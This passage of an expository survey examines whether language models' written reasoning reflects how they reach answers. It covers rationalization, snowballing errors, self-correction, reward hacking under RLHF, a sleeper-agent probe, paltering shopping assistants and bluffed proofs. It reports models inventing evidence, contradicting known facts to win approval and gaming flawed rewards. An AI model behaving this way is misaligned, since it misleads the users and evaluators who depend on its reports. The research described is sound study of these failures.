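If the answer has a probability of 0.9 with the chain and 0.1 without it, necessity is about 0.91. Necessity is zero if the probability is 0.9 either way, because the answer did not depend on the chain. A further test rewords the chain to check whether the model has hidden information in its phrasing, and another replaces it with a chain about an unrelated task to check whether only its length matters.

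The necessity score fell during training, as the researchers had predicted. However, the prompt still contained the right answer when they removed the chain, so the test showed that a model doesn't need to derive an answer it can read in the prompt. This is a useful check on the formula, but detecting a model that has reached a wrong answer without any visible source is much harder.

Some developers produce such explanations on purpose. They have many questions with reliable answers but few with written solutions, so they show a model the answer, ask it to write the steps, and train another model on the result. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how much the visible answer shapes these explanations. One of their measures counts the distinctive words that an explanation shares with the answer.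 Another calculates how much seeing the answer reduces the model's uncertainty about each next token, averaged over the explanation. A large average reduction means that the answer guided the writing throughout.

Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end slightly reduced the shared words, from 41.9 to 40.2 on the researchers' scale, but raised the token-by-token measure from 47.5 to 52.5. Peng and colleagues suggest that a model has to keep track of an answer to avoid stating it. Asking first for an abstract outline of the steps worked better, lowering the two scores to 30.3 and 33.3 respectively. An argument can therefore depend on its conclusion at every step without mentioning it.

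After training on these chains, Qwen3-8B's score on the 2025 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, fell from 70.0 percent to 33.3 percent. The score fell less with chains based on outlines, to 44.2 percent for the best version. Peng and colleagues blame the fall partly on the training questions, which contained little mathematics at that level. They did not report an AIME score for a model trained on chains written without the answer, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to rationalization. In a smaller experiment with open-ended questions, training on chains written with the answer led to a slightly lower score (44.0) than training on chains written without it (45.2).

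### Problems that need the written steps

A model is less able to choose its answer in advance if it can't solve the problem without writing out its reasoning. Lanham and colleagues found that written reasoning changed the same model's answers more often on harder addition problems than on easier ones. On seven of their eight sets of questions, it also changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of a 175-billion-parameter model, probably because the larger model could answer more questions without it. A stronger model may therefore be able to choose an answer first and rationalize it afterward on a problem that a weaker model has to work through in writing.

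Training also matters. Cox and colleagues repeated their experiments on GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model. Their probes predicted its answers much less well than the other models' answers on every task except anachronisms, and steering had almost no effect even on that task. They suggest that this model works out more of its answer in the chain of thought, although their steering method may not suit it.

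On hard problems, a model's response can also state conclusions that its reasoning doesn't support. Arcuschin and colleagues gave six models 215 problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. They examined only the correct answers, looking for clearly illogical steps that the answer depended on and the model did not acknowledge. One problem asked for every positive whole number n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one combination for n = 2, which failed. The response then cited a "careful examination of the constraints" and concluded that only n = 1 works. The answer is right, but one failed attempt doesn't rule out other combinations for n = 2 or solutions for larger values of n.

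In a separate conversation, the same model recognised the step as invalid, but that does not show where the answer came from. The model may have remembered the answer or guessed it from the first two cases. Memory of published solutions can't explain every case, since the researchers found similar shortcuts on the 2024 exam, which took place after the models' training data ended. Reasoning models took such shortcuts about 17 percentage points less often. However, Arcuschin and colleagues expect the problem to continue in later models unless training starts to reward more than the final answer.

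A problem's difficulty also does little to stop a model from justifying a wrong answer it got from somewhere else. In *Unspoken Hints*, correct hints helped most on difficult tasks. A wrong hint could do the most harm on those tasks, because a model that can't work out the answer has little basis for rejecting one the user supplies. The user who suggested 42 would then get a derivation of 42, and would have to redo the long calculation to find that its result was not 7.

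## Justifications that grow from an early wrong statement

After a language model writes a wrong answer, the most likely continuation is usually a justification of that answer. Researchers call it snowballing when an early false statement leads a model to make more that are consistent with it. An answer that forms inside a model before it writes anything can have a similar effect, but in snowballing a reader can find the early mistake in the text.

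### Answering first and reasoning first

A model can produce an answer and its reasons in either order:

- **Answer first:** draw the answer from p(answer | question), then the reasons from p(reasons | question, answer).
- **Reasons first:** draw the reasons from p(reasons | question), then the answer from p(answer | question, reasons).

The vertical bar means "given". When a model answers first, it draws its reasons from a distribution that favours text consistent with that answer. If the answer is wrong, the model is unlikely to continue with sound reasoning towards the right one.

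In probability theory, it makes no difference whether the answer or the reasons come first, because multiplying the two terms gives the probability of the same pair either way. But a model's probabilities need not be consistent with each other. To get p(answer | question) right, the computation of a single token would have to account for every line of reasoning the model might write.

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) argues that models can't work out the answers to some questions within a single token. A model does a limited amount of sequential computation per token, and theoretical results suggest that this is too little for problems with many dependent steps, such as finding a route through a large network. The argument relies on standard but unproved conjectures about computation and applies only when the problem is large enough.

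### Three sets of questions from 2023

Zhang and colleagues wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions and gave them to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4. One set asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime, and the correct answer was always yes. Another asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college. The third listed 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asked whether a series of flights connected two of them. The correct answer in these two sets was always no. The first token of the response was "Yes" or "No" 98 percent of the time for ChatGPT and 96 percent for GPT-4.

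One of the numbers was 9677, which is prime. To show this by trial division, a person would have to test the 25 primes up to 97. GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677, but the product is 9685. Any factorisation into smaller numbers would have been false, so the model could only have avoided a false explanation by withdrawing its answer.

The invented factorisation is close enough to pass a rough estimate, but the last digits show that it is wrong. Since 3 × 5 = 15, the product must end in 5, not 7. When the researchers asked GPT-4 separately about 13, it indicated that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

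The researchers ran the same kind of check on the other wrong answers by taking the false claim from each explanation and asking the same model about it in a new conversation. They also repeated the original questions with the instruction "Let's think step by step".

| Questions | Model | Wrong answers | False claims rejected separately | Wrong answers with step-by-step instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
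| Prime numbers | ChatGPT | 339 of 500 | 125 of 339 (37%) | 2 of 500 |
| Prime numbers | GPT-4 | 374 of 500 | 346 of 374 (93%) | 37 of 500 |
| Senators | ChatGPT | 153 of 500 | 98 of 153 (64%) | 0 of 500 |
| Senators | GPT-4 | 435 of 500 | 323 of 435 (74%) | 0 of 500 |
| Flights | ChatGPT | 410 of 500 | 396 of 410 (97%) | 139 of 500 |
| Flights | GPT-4 | 442 of 500 | 417 of 442 (94%) | 21 of 500 |

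The error rates don't measure how well the models tell primes from other numbers. Every question in a set had the same right answer, so a model that leaned towards the other answer would get most of them wrong. The researchers chose this design because a wrong answer would then need a specific false claim to support it.

Some of these claims appeared alongside true ones. In one flight question, GPT-4 gave a route from F to H, K, G, B and finally I. It made up the flight from K to G, but the other four were on the list. In a senator question, it wrote that John P. Hale of New Hampshire graduated from Bowdoin College and later attended the University of Pennsylvania Law School. When asked separately whether Hale's alma mater was the University of Pennsylvania, it answered no and named Bowdoin.

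### Why it matters that the model could reject its own claim

If a model rejects a claim when asked about it on its own but makes that claim after a wrong answer, the earlier text is a better explanation than a gap in the model's knowledge, which is how people often explain false statements. Giving the model better sources would not have helped much with the flight from K to G, because the question already listed every flight. Asking about the claim in a new conversation, however, can catch errors that the model would otherwise defend.

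The prime numbers are weaker evidence than the other two sets that GPT-4 can recognise its mistakes. Every proposed factor was false, so a model that tended to say no to questions about numbers would have appeared to recognise its mistakes, and GPT-4 did say no to most of the original prime questions. A general tendency to say no can't explain the results on the other sets, where GPT-4 wrongly said yes to most of the original questions and then rejected most of its own supporting claims.

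Choosing tokens more randomly made little difference. GPT-4's average error rate was 83 percent when it always took the most likely token and 82 percent at the most random setting the researchers tried. Reasoning before answering helped far more, as the last column of the table shows, but a mistake in the reasoning could still lead to more mistakes. In one flight problem, ChatGPT wrote that there were three flights from city E when there were only two, and then chose the flight that didn't exist.

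Zhang and colleagues suggest that training is the cause, because a model learns to continue text that people wrote but in use has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) describes the effect in terms of learned associations, where a false premise or repeated wrong answers strengthen the link to a false continuation. The 2023 paper proposes training models on examples that contain a wrong solution, an admission that it was wrong and then the right solution.

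### Models that can go back

Reasoning models often write words such as "wait" or "alternatively" in their chains of thought and then try again. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) measured how much this helps. He put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, then let the model continue. For example, a model corrected the claim that 1 + 1 is 3 when it appeared in the user's message, but ended its reply without correcting it when the claim appeared there.

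His measure of the difference, which he calls the blind spot, is

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after the model's "own" error ÷ accuracy after the user's error)

A blind spot value of 1 means that the model never recovers from an error in its own reply, though it can recover from the same error in the user's message. Fourteen open models without reasoning training averaged 0.645. Reasoning models had small or negative values.

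The model Qwen3-32B can run with or without reasoning. After planted errors, it reached the right answer 4.5 percent of the time without reasoning and 89.4 percent of the time with it. Adding only the word "Wait" after the error, with reasoning still off, raised the rate to 79.3 percent. Even without reasoning, the model could evidently correct most of these errors, but it rarely began to do so unprompted.

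Tsui traces this to training data. In the ordinary training sets he examined, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "hold on", while in two large sets written by reasoning models it contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning a small model on 5,306 examples with corrections reduced its blind spot on a mathematical test by 76 percent, although nearly all the examples were about other subjects. A later paper, *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), treats it as an open question why writing a token makes a model less able to detect an error in it.

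Tests with planted errors overestimate how many errors models can correct. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and moved them into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. ChatGPT and GPT-4 rejected their own claims far more often in 2023. The gap is probably due largely to the questions, since checking whether 13 divides 9677 is easier than finding the fault in a whole solution.

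### How often reasoning models recover

Other experiments found that reasoning models recover much less reliably from some early mistakes. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled reasoning chains from two small models on competition problems, cut each chain at its first "Alternatively", and made the model answer there. When that early answer was wrong, the full chain's final accuracy was on average 40 percent lower than when it was right. Some of those openings may have been unfinished rather than mistaken, so this comparison alone doesn't show that errors persisted.

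The researchers also planted errors in the models' reasoning. They took the summary from a correct solution, removed the sentences that stated the answer, and changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever else it appeared. They gave this to each model as the start of its own reasoning, followed by "Alternatively". One model's accuracy fell from 94.8 percent with the unaltered summary to 28.5 percent with the altered one, and the other's fell from 71.4 to 37.0 percent. Neither model wrote much more after the altered summary than after the unaltered one, so a chain of reasoning that changes direction doesn't necessarily recheck what came before.

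In a harder test with 53 questions, Liao and colleagues used only wrong openings from which two models had failed to recover. Most of the models they then tested scored 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points lower when continuing from these openings than when starting afresh, a difference of two to six questions. The largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, showed no drop in score.

Models have more trouble recovering from longer mistakes. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, inserted complete wrong solutions into the reasoning of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. One solution ended with an assurance that its answer of 1/9 could be trusted, when the right answer was 3/56. Instructing the models to look for mistakes changed their performance very little. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped, but accuracy was still at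 most about half of what the models achieved without the inserted text. The models were also poor at recognising these wrong solutions when asked about them separately, so failure to spot the errors may explain more of the result here than in the 2023 experiments.

Yang and colleagues read 30 failures in which a model had been given the start of an irrelevant solution. In 29 of them, the model paused at least once to reconsider, but it only rechecked details of the irrelevant problem. Such reasoning could easily mislead a reader who takes "wait" as a sign of careful checking.

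These experiments used open models because researchers needed to write into the model's reasoning, which most commercial services don't allow. The results therefore provide little evidence about the strongest current systems. The researchers also planted the text, whereas *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) studied failures that arose naturally. It measured how often models reached the right answer despite at least one detected failure in their reasoning. On tasks that reward step-by-step work, reasoning models did so two to three times as often as ordinary ones, but on one set of visual puzzles the rate was still only 23 percent. On a set of logic questions, the ordinary models recovered more often.

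Reasoning helps partly because models make fewer mistakes in the first place. On two sets of questions about images, 32 to 45 percent of the reasoning models' chains had logical failures, compared with 53 to 55 percent for ordinary models. The two kinds of model recovered at similar rates.

Developers are also training models to recover from early errors, much as the 2023 paper proposed. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) turns a model's failed attempts into examples of self-correction. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) has the model practise from partway through its own wrong solutions. It tests recovery by cutting a wrong solution at every 10 percent of its length, from 10 to 90 percent, and letting the model continue from each point.

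### Confidence that rises too early

A chain can put its reasons first and still work backwards from an answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, try to detect this by measuring when the model commits to an answer. After each step, their method interrupts the chain, makes the model answer immediately, and examines the probabilities (p) of every possible first token of that answer:

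confidence = Σ p log p

This score is the negative of entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. If two tokens are equally likely, the score is −0.69. If one has a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01, the score is −0.06. The method plots the score across the whole chain and measures the area under the curve. A large area means the model committed to an answer early, which the researchers treat as a sign that it took a shortcut and wrote the steps to fit that answer.

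The researchers created shortcuts in three ways. Some prompts gave the correct answer as a Stanford professor's opinion. Others contained the correct answer without labeling it, and the researchers had trained the model on similar prompts until it learned to use such answers. For the third, they trained the model with a faulty reward that accepted any multiple of 5 in mathematics, or any answer containing a 2 in programming.

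One problem asked for the constant term of (1 + x²)(1 − 1/x)⁶. The model trained with the faulty reward correctly found the two contributions, 1 and 15. It then wrote that adding them gives the constant term, but answered 15 instead of 16.

The table gives the chance that the method scores a random shortcut above a random faithful chain. The ranges cover three models.

| Source of the shortcut | Mathematics | Programming | Shortcut answers are |
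|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's suggestion | 0.78–0.83 | 0.64–0.71 | Right |
| Unannounced answer in the prompt | 0.86–0.94 | 0.69–0.77 | Right |
| Faulty reward | 0.90–0.95 | 0.70–0.77 | Wrong |

The answers in the top two rows are right by definition, since the researchers counted a chain as a shortcut only if the model succeeded with the hint and failed without it. Only the last row, then, tests the method on wrong answers. The researchers also had GPT-4o read the chains and look for shortcuts. On the faulty-reward mathematics problems, it scored 0.60 to 0.62 on a measure that combines false alarms and missed cases, while the confidence method scored 0.88 to 0.95. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a newer model might do better.

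The three models had only 3 to 4 billion parameters, and the method needs access to their token probabilities. The method was less accurate when a model had only begun to learn a shortcut. It also uses only the first token of each answer, which may reveal little about a long answer such as a program. Zhang, Liu and colleagues chose difficult mathematics problems, where early confidence is suspicious, but on an easy question a model may be confident early because it knows the answer.

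A bigger gap is that the faithful chains in these tests all had right answers, so the results don't show whether the method can tell shortcuts from ordinary mistakes. If a model works through a problem, makes a mistake halfway and only then becomes confident in a wrong answer, the method would probably rate its reasoning as faithful and miss the error.

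## Whether training on human approval teaches models to argue for wrong answers

A reward that accepts any multiple of 5 is an obvious mistake. Human approval is a far better reward, but people also approve some wrong answers. A model can therefore gain approval by being right more often or by giving wrong answers that people are more likely to approve.

Suppose evaluators approve every right answer. If p is the model's accuracy and m is the miss rate, then

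approval = p + (1 − p)m

If a model is right half the time, and evaluators approve all of its correct answers and 30 percent of its wrong ones, its approval rate is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. If evaluators instead approve 50 percent of the wrong answers, the approval rate rises to 0.75 with no change in accuracy. If they still approve only 30 percent, the model has to raise its accuracy to about 64 percent to reach 0.75. Training that rewards only approval rewards both changes equally.

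According to the formula, raising accuracy by one percentage point raises approval by 1 − m points, while raising the miss rate by one point raises approval by 1 − p points. So whenever m is larger than p, more convincing arguments raise approval more, point for point, than better accuracy does. This is most likely on hard questions, which the model seldom gets right and evaluators struggle to check.

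Real evaluators also reject some right answers. If they approve a share r of the right answers, approval becomes pr + (1 − p)m, and raising accuracy by one percentage point raises approval by only r − m points. Evaluators who can't tell right answers from wrong ones approve both at the same rate, so r equals m and accuracy adds nothing. The model can then gain approval only by making its answers more convincing, whether or not they are right.

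### An experiment with paid evaluators

Wen and colleagues tested with real people whether RLHF teaches models to argue convincingly for wrong answers. They distinguish three rewards. The true reward is whether an output is correct. The human reward is whether a person with limited time judges it correct. The training reward is an automatic substitute for the human one, such as a reward model's score. A model is reward hacking when it raises its training reward without doing better at the real task. This does limited harm if people can see that the outputs are bad, so the experiment measured whether the model also became better at fooling people.

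The reading task used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. The researchers reduced the four options to two, the right answer and the most popular wrong one, and had a small model, Llama-2-7B, choose one and argue for it. The programming task used APPS, a set of algorithmic problems, for which another small model wrote solutions in Python.

The reading model was trained in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model was specific to the task and was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, collected in an earlier study. The other was general and was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' replies.

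The researchers had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for the programming task. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This crude reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as well as the evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63), and better than actual correctness did (0.49).

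Thirty-five freelancers, all native English speakers, judged the reading answers. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. They could see the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. The researchers had started with 45 freelancers and 20 students but dropped those who did poorly in a training round, including some who simply agreed with the model.

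Evaluators on the reading task earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. On the programming task, pay ranged from $9 for a fully confident correct verdict to $1 for a fully confident wrong one. Each task had 250 questions. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and training reward | Miss rate before and after | Evaluators' error rate before and after | Rise in approval |
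|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 points |

Accuracy hardly improved in any of the three cases. The miss rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the rise.

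In the first row, approval rose by only 6 points, although evaluators accepted far more wrong answers. If accuracy stayed level, the approval and error rates imply that evaluators also accepted fewer right answers, by almost 5 per 100 answers, right and wrong combined. Training would then have made the arguments for both right and wrong answers harder to judge. In the other two rows, by the same calculation, nearly all of the rise in approval came from wrong answers.

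The error rate rose for 71 percent of the evaluators in the first case, 76 percent in the second and 90 percent in the third, so the results don't come from a few gullible people. The programming result is the least certain statistically (p = 0.049) because it comes from ten people. The evaluators also didn't become careless, since they used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after the model's training, and spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds against 540).

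As a control, the researchers also trained models directly on the true reward. Accuracy improved, and the miss rate rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. On reading questions, the control model's explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure. Whether reinforcement learning makes arguments misleading therefore depends on what the reward measures.

### A probe that did not find the problem

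Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong outputs from the model's activations. They started from a method that had worked on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Like Cox and colleagues' probes, the method compares a model's activations with a direction. This direction is the difference between the activations for "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "yes" and those for the same question followed by "no".

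This simple probe had separated the sleeper agent's bad programs from its good ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.993. On the model trained with RLHF, it did little better than guessing, even after the researchers replaced the direction with a small neural network and kept the best of many settings.

One possible explanation is that only the sleeper agent had an internal state that marked its code as faulty. It had learned two ways of writing code and a signal for switching between them. A model that writes a faulty program because it can't write a correct one may have no such state. Success on a model that researchers trained to misbehave is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on ordinary mistakes that happen to be persuasive.

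### What an audit found in the code

The reading results look much weaker after an audit by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, posted in December 2025 and published in revised form at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. Hoping to build on the experiment, they first repeated the reading task with the general reward model, using the original code. As in the original experiment, the reward model's scores rose while accuracy fell slightly.

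Then they noticed that each trained model gave one letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time. Even the starting model the original researchers released answered B 88.5 percent of the time. A model that tries to answer questions about a story should not favor one letter this strongly.

The code had cut off each story after 482 tokens, though the stories average about 5,000 and Llama 2 can take in 4,096. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, and it classified about 86 to 88 percent of the shortened ones as lacking the information needed to answer the question, so in most cases the model in training could only guess. GPT-4o can be wrong about this, but it answered at least 92 percent of the questions correctly from the full stories.

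The reward models received even less information. They saw the question, the two options and the model's argument, but no part of the story, so they could not check whether a quotation was real or whether the passage supported the answer. In the approval formula, r and m were nearly equal, so a more accurate model would have received almost no extra reward. A model that could see little of the story would also have lost no reward by inventing evidence, which may be why its arguments contained fabrications such as the economic statistics about open access.

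Chandna and colleagues write that the paper does not mention these features of the setup. A table in the paper's appendix does list the reward models' inputs, and the story is not among them, but a reader could easily overlook this.

The auditors then corrected the setup. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, and switched to Llama-3.1-8B because Llama 2 can't process texts that long. They also asked the model to reason before answering, rather than give its answer first as in the original setup, and rewrote the reward model's instructions.

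| Run on reading questions, general reward model | Accuracy before and after RLHF | Reward rises while accuracy falls? |
|---|---|---|
| Original setup | About 52% → about 50% | Yes |
| New model and instructions, story still missing or cut | Little better than guessing | No |
| New model and instructions, full story | 49% → 72% | No |

With the full story, RLHF instead made the model much more accurate, and the reward hacking disappeared. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. The training curve in the appendix shows a rise from 36 to 70 percent, but the gain is large in both cases.

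In the middle row, the reward hacking had already disappeared before Chandna and colleagues restored the missing and shortened stories. This complicates their claim that those gaps in the stories were entirely responsible for it. The change of model or the new instructions must have been enough to remove it in that run, but they did not test these two changes separately. They argue that the original finding is fragile either way, since it does not survive a switch to a newer model or a modest improvement in the instructions. That criticism is fair, but it does not show that the missing stories caused the reward hacking. Restoring the stories clearly did cause most of the gain in accuracy.

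Their definition of reward hacking also requires accuracy to fall. A model whose accuracy stays near 50 percent while its arguments become more convincing doesn't meet the definition, although Wen and colleagues reported something close to this.

### What the audit did not test

The auditors had no human evaluators, so they could not measure a miss rate, which can rise even as accuracy improves. Their corrected model still got 28 percent of the questions wrong, and nobody in that experiment checked whether its arguments for those answers had become harder to reject.

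Before RLHF, with an accuracy of 49 percent and the original miss rate of 46.7 percent, evaluators would accept wrong answers to about 24 percent of all questions. If accuracy then rose to 72 percent, as in the audit, and the miss rate rose to 70.2 percent, as in the original experiment, they would accept wrong answers to about 20 percent. In this rough calculation, people would be misled slightly less often overall but would be much worse at spotting the wrong answers that remained.

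The audit also covers only one of the three cases. Each run needed eight high-end graphics processors for about three days, and the auditors had a small academic budget. They did not repeat the experiment with the task-specific reward model, although they see no reason it would not have the same problem, since it was also trained without the story.

For programming, the auditors examined the code but did not retrain the model. They found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. A tight limit could encourage dense programs that are harder for people to read. However, in the version they posted in 2025, the auditors said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result.

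The programming result is therefore the better evidence for unintended sophistry. The reward used in training could distinguish many wrong programs from right ones, but it relied on only a few easy tests, as the human evaluators did. After training, wrong programs often passed every test an evaluator wrote.

### The original authors' reply

The original authors replied that the weaknesses in the reward models were deliberate, because they wanted to study the effects of flawed supervision. They describe the trained model as a "model organism", meaning one built with a particular fault so that researchers can examine it. They had not prompted the model to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception.

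They also defended the setup as realistic. They said that common reinforcement learning software shortens long inputs and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this, even if the largest ones have it. They withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have too little time to check a long document. Evaluators in the earlier study that supplied the reward model's training data had not seen the whole story either.

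The comparison with hurried people is partly fair. Before RLHF, evaluators who had the story and three minutes chose the right one of two answers only 57 to 59 percent of the time, not far above guessing. But Chandna and colleagues point out that evaluators in the earlier study had help that the reward models lacked, including a tool that showed whether a quotation came from the story. The comparison also doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the model that had to answer. Hurried evaluators are normal in RLHF, but a developer who wants a model to answer questions about a document would normally let it read the document.

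The reply also fits poorly with the original paper, which presented its method as a standard form of RLHF and contrasted it with earlier work that used "brittle rewards designed to be hacked". The authors accept that intention is a matter of degree and that people may disagree about where to draw the line, but they still describe the result as unintended.

Nobody claims that the researchers tried to make the model deceptive, but people disagree about whether their training conditions were ordinary enough for the result to apply to other models. The conditions for the reading task were not, so the rises of about 24 points in the miss rate should not be used to estimate what RLHF usually does.

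### A shopping assistant that had the facts

The reading model mostly lacked the information it needed, which leaves open what happens when a model has it. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined models from other work that were trained with RLHF for immediate user satisfaction. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without regard for its truth.

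In their main test, a model helps a customer who wants a product with a certain feature, such as 8K resolution, but can see only the prices. The researchers made three versions of each of 1,200 situations. The model's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature in one version, showed that it lacked the feature in another, and left this unclear in the third. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B told the customer that that product had the feature.

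| What the model's information said | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The most direct evidence is in the last row, where the prompt contained the correct information and the model still contradicted it about two thirds of the time after training. False claims were even more common when the information was missing.

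Liang and colleagues also measured whether the training had changed what the model treated as true or only what it claimed. They asked it multiple-choice questions about the same facts and took the probability of its answer as a measure of its internal belief. They then calculated

Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

The index is close to 0 if a model asserts statements it assigns a high probability and denies those it assigns a low one. It is also close to 0 if the model consistently does the opposite, because its claims still depend on its beliefs. It is close to 1 if claims and beliefs are unrelated. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF. The link between the model's claims and its beliefs had weakened more than the beliefs had deteriorated.

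This supports the view that training for approval can lead a model to say things that don't reflect the information it has, though the measure of belief is indirect. RLHF might also change how a model answers multiple-choice questions.

The training also increased misleading statements that were literally true, which checking each sentence for truth would not catch. For example, a financial assistant might mention an investment fund's strong past returns but leave out its high risk. Liang and colleagues call this paltering. It became 57.8 percent more frequent in the shopping test and did more damage to customers' decisions. They estimated its effect on a score for how well each purchase suited the customer. A paltering statement lowered the score by 0.49 before RLHF and by 0.89 after, while the harm from unsupported claims hardly changed.

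Meanwhile, satisfaction went up, and more than 80 percent of the trained model's replies received the highest rating. Ratings at the end of a conversation can't reflect what a customer discovers when the product arrives without the feature.

The effect was much smaller outside the shop. The four forms of misleading language tracked rose by about 8 to 10 percent in 2,400 other situations, in which models played 100 kinds of assistant, and by about 4 to 10 percent on political questions. The labels came from a model, o3-mini, which agreed with the majority of human raters 70 to 90 percent of the time. But the human raters agreed with each other only slightly, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

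The experiment also provides more evidence about unsupported claims than about flawed reasoning. When a model's output falsely describes a television as having 8K resolution, the customer gets a false premise but no argument to examine. In the cases from Wen and colleagues, the persuasion came from the argument itself.

### From an incentive to an effect in ordinary training

Both sides in the dispute over the reading experiment accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Chandna and colleagues call this clearly true in theory and say it has happened in deployed products, but in those cases developers trained on feedback from users. They distinguish this from feedback by annotators paid to judge outputs.

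The distinction matters because developers can give annotators instructions, sources and more time, while users usually rate a reply on how it seems at that moment, like the customers in the shopping test. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) warn against training on feedback that a model can game. Carroll is also one of the three auditors, and he criticizes the reading experiment even though he thinks such training can go wrong.

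Theory helps explain how an incentive changes a model's behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines uncritical agreement with the user and sets out conditions under which a bias in people's preferences passes into the reward model and then into the trained model. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) shows mathematically that a very small error in the reward can change which behaviour earns the most reward.

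Suppose a sound answer earns a score of 0.80 and a persuasive wrong answer earns 0.79. A model that always gives the highest-scoring answer will give the sound one. If a slight bias among the raters raises the wrong answer's score to 0.81, the model will always give that answer instead. Xu's analysis finds that small changes in scores can cause this kind of switch when several outputs score almost equally well, which is common when a question allows many different explanations.

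Developers can make the jump smaller by also rewarding varied outputs. For example, a model might choose between the two answers with probabilities in proportion to e^(score/0.1). It would then give the sound answer 52.5 percent of the time before the bias and 47.5 percent after it. However, it would give the worse answer quite often even with a perfect reward.

Xu treats the findings of Wen and colleagues as an instance of such a jump, but the theory can't predict how often jumps happen in practice. It describes the best possible behaviour under a given reward, and actual training may stop well short of that. The audit also provides a simpler explanation for the reading results, since a reward model without access to the story has much more than a small error.

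Some evidence from publicly released models suggests that training on human approval does not always make answers more deceptive. An appendix to *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) compares saved training stages (checkpoints) from two families of models. Some had only learned to imitate good replies, while others had also learned from people's preferences between replies. The researchers measured "faking", in which a model appears to go along with a harmful request but gives an answer that would not work. Faking was slightly less common after preference training, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.44).

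The comparison covered six checkpoints, too few to detect anything but a very large difference. It also concerned harmful requests, where a useless answer may be the safer one, rather than honest questions that a model gets wrong. But the released models, unlike the reading model, had gone through ordinary preference training.

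## Unjustified steps and bluffing in mathematical proofs

A mathematical proof is itself the answer to be judged, unlike the arguments in the experiments on human approval, which were only a means of persuading evaluators that an answer was right. A proof should guarantee its conclusion, so it fails if the conclusion depends on one unsupported claim, even if every other step is correct and the theorem is true.

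Unsupported claims are hard to spot because good proofs contain them too. Mathematicians leave out steps that their readers can supply. Suppose a proof shows that a number is divisible by 2 and by 3, and continues, "It follows immediately that the number is divisible by 6." The writer has left out the reason, that 2 and 3 have no common factor, but most readers can fill it in. Now suppose another proof shows that a number is divisible by 4 and by 6, and continues, "It follows immediately that the number is divisible by 24." This step looks the same but is wrong, since 12 is divisible by 4 and by 6 but not by 24.

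The omission about 6 is a repairable gap, because the claim is true and someone can add the missing reason. The claim about 24 is false, so adding detail won't fix it, and the proof needs a different route, if there is one. Research also involves claims that nobody has proved or refuted, and a reader may not know whether such a claim is a gap or an error.

### From olympiad problems to research problems

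Petrov and colleagues drew attention to the problem in *Proof or Bluff?* (2025). Human graders marked reasoning models' full solutions to problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The models did very badly. They often treated crucial steps as trivial, and they presented failed attempts as finished proofs.

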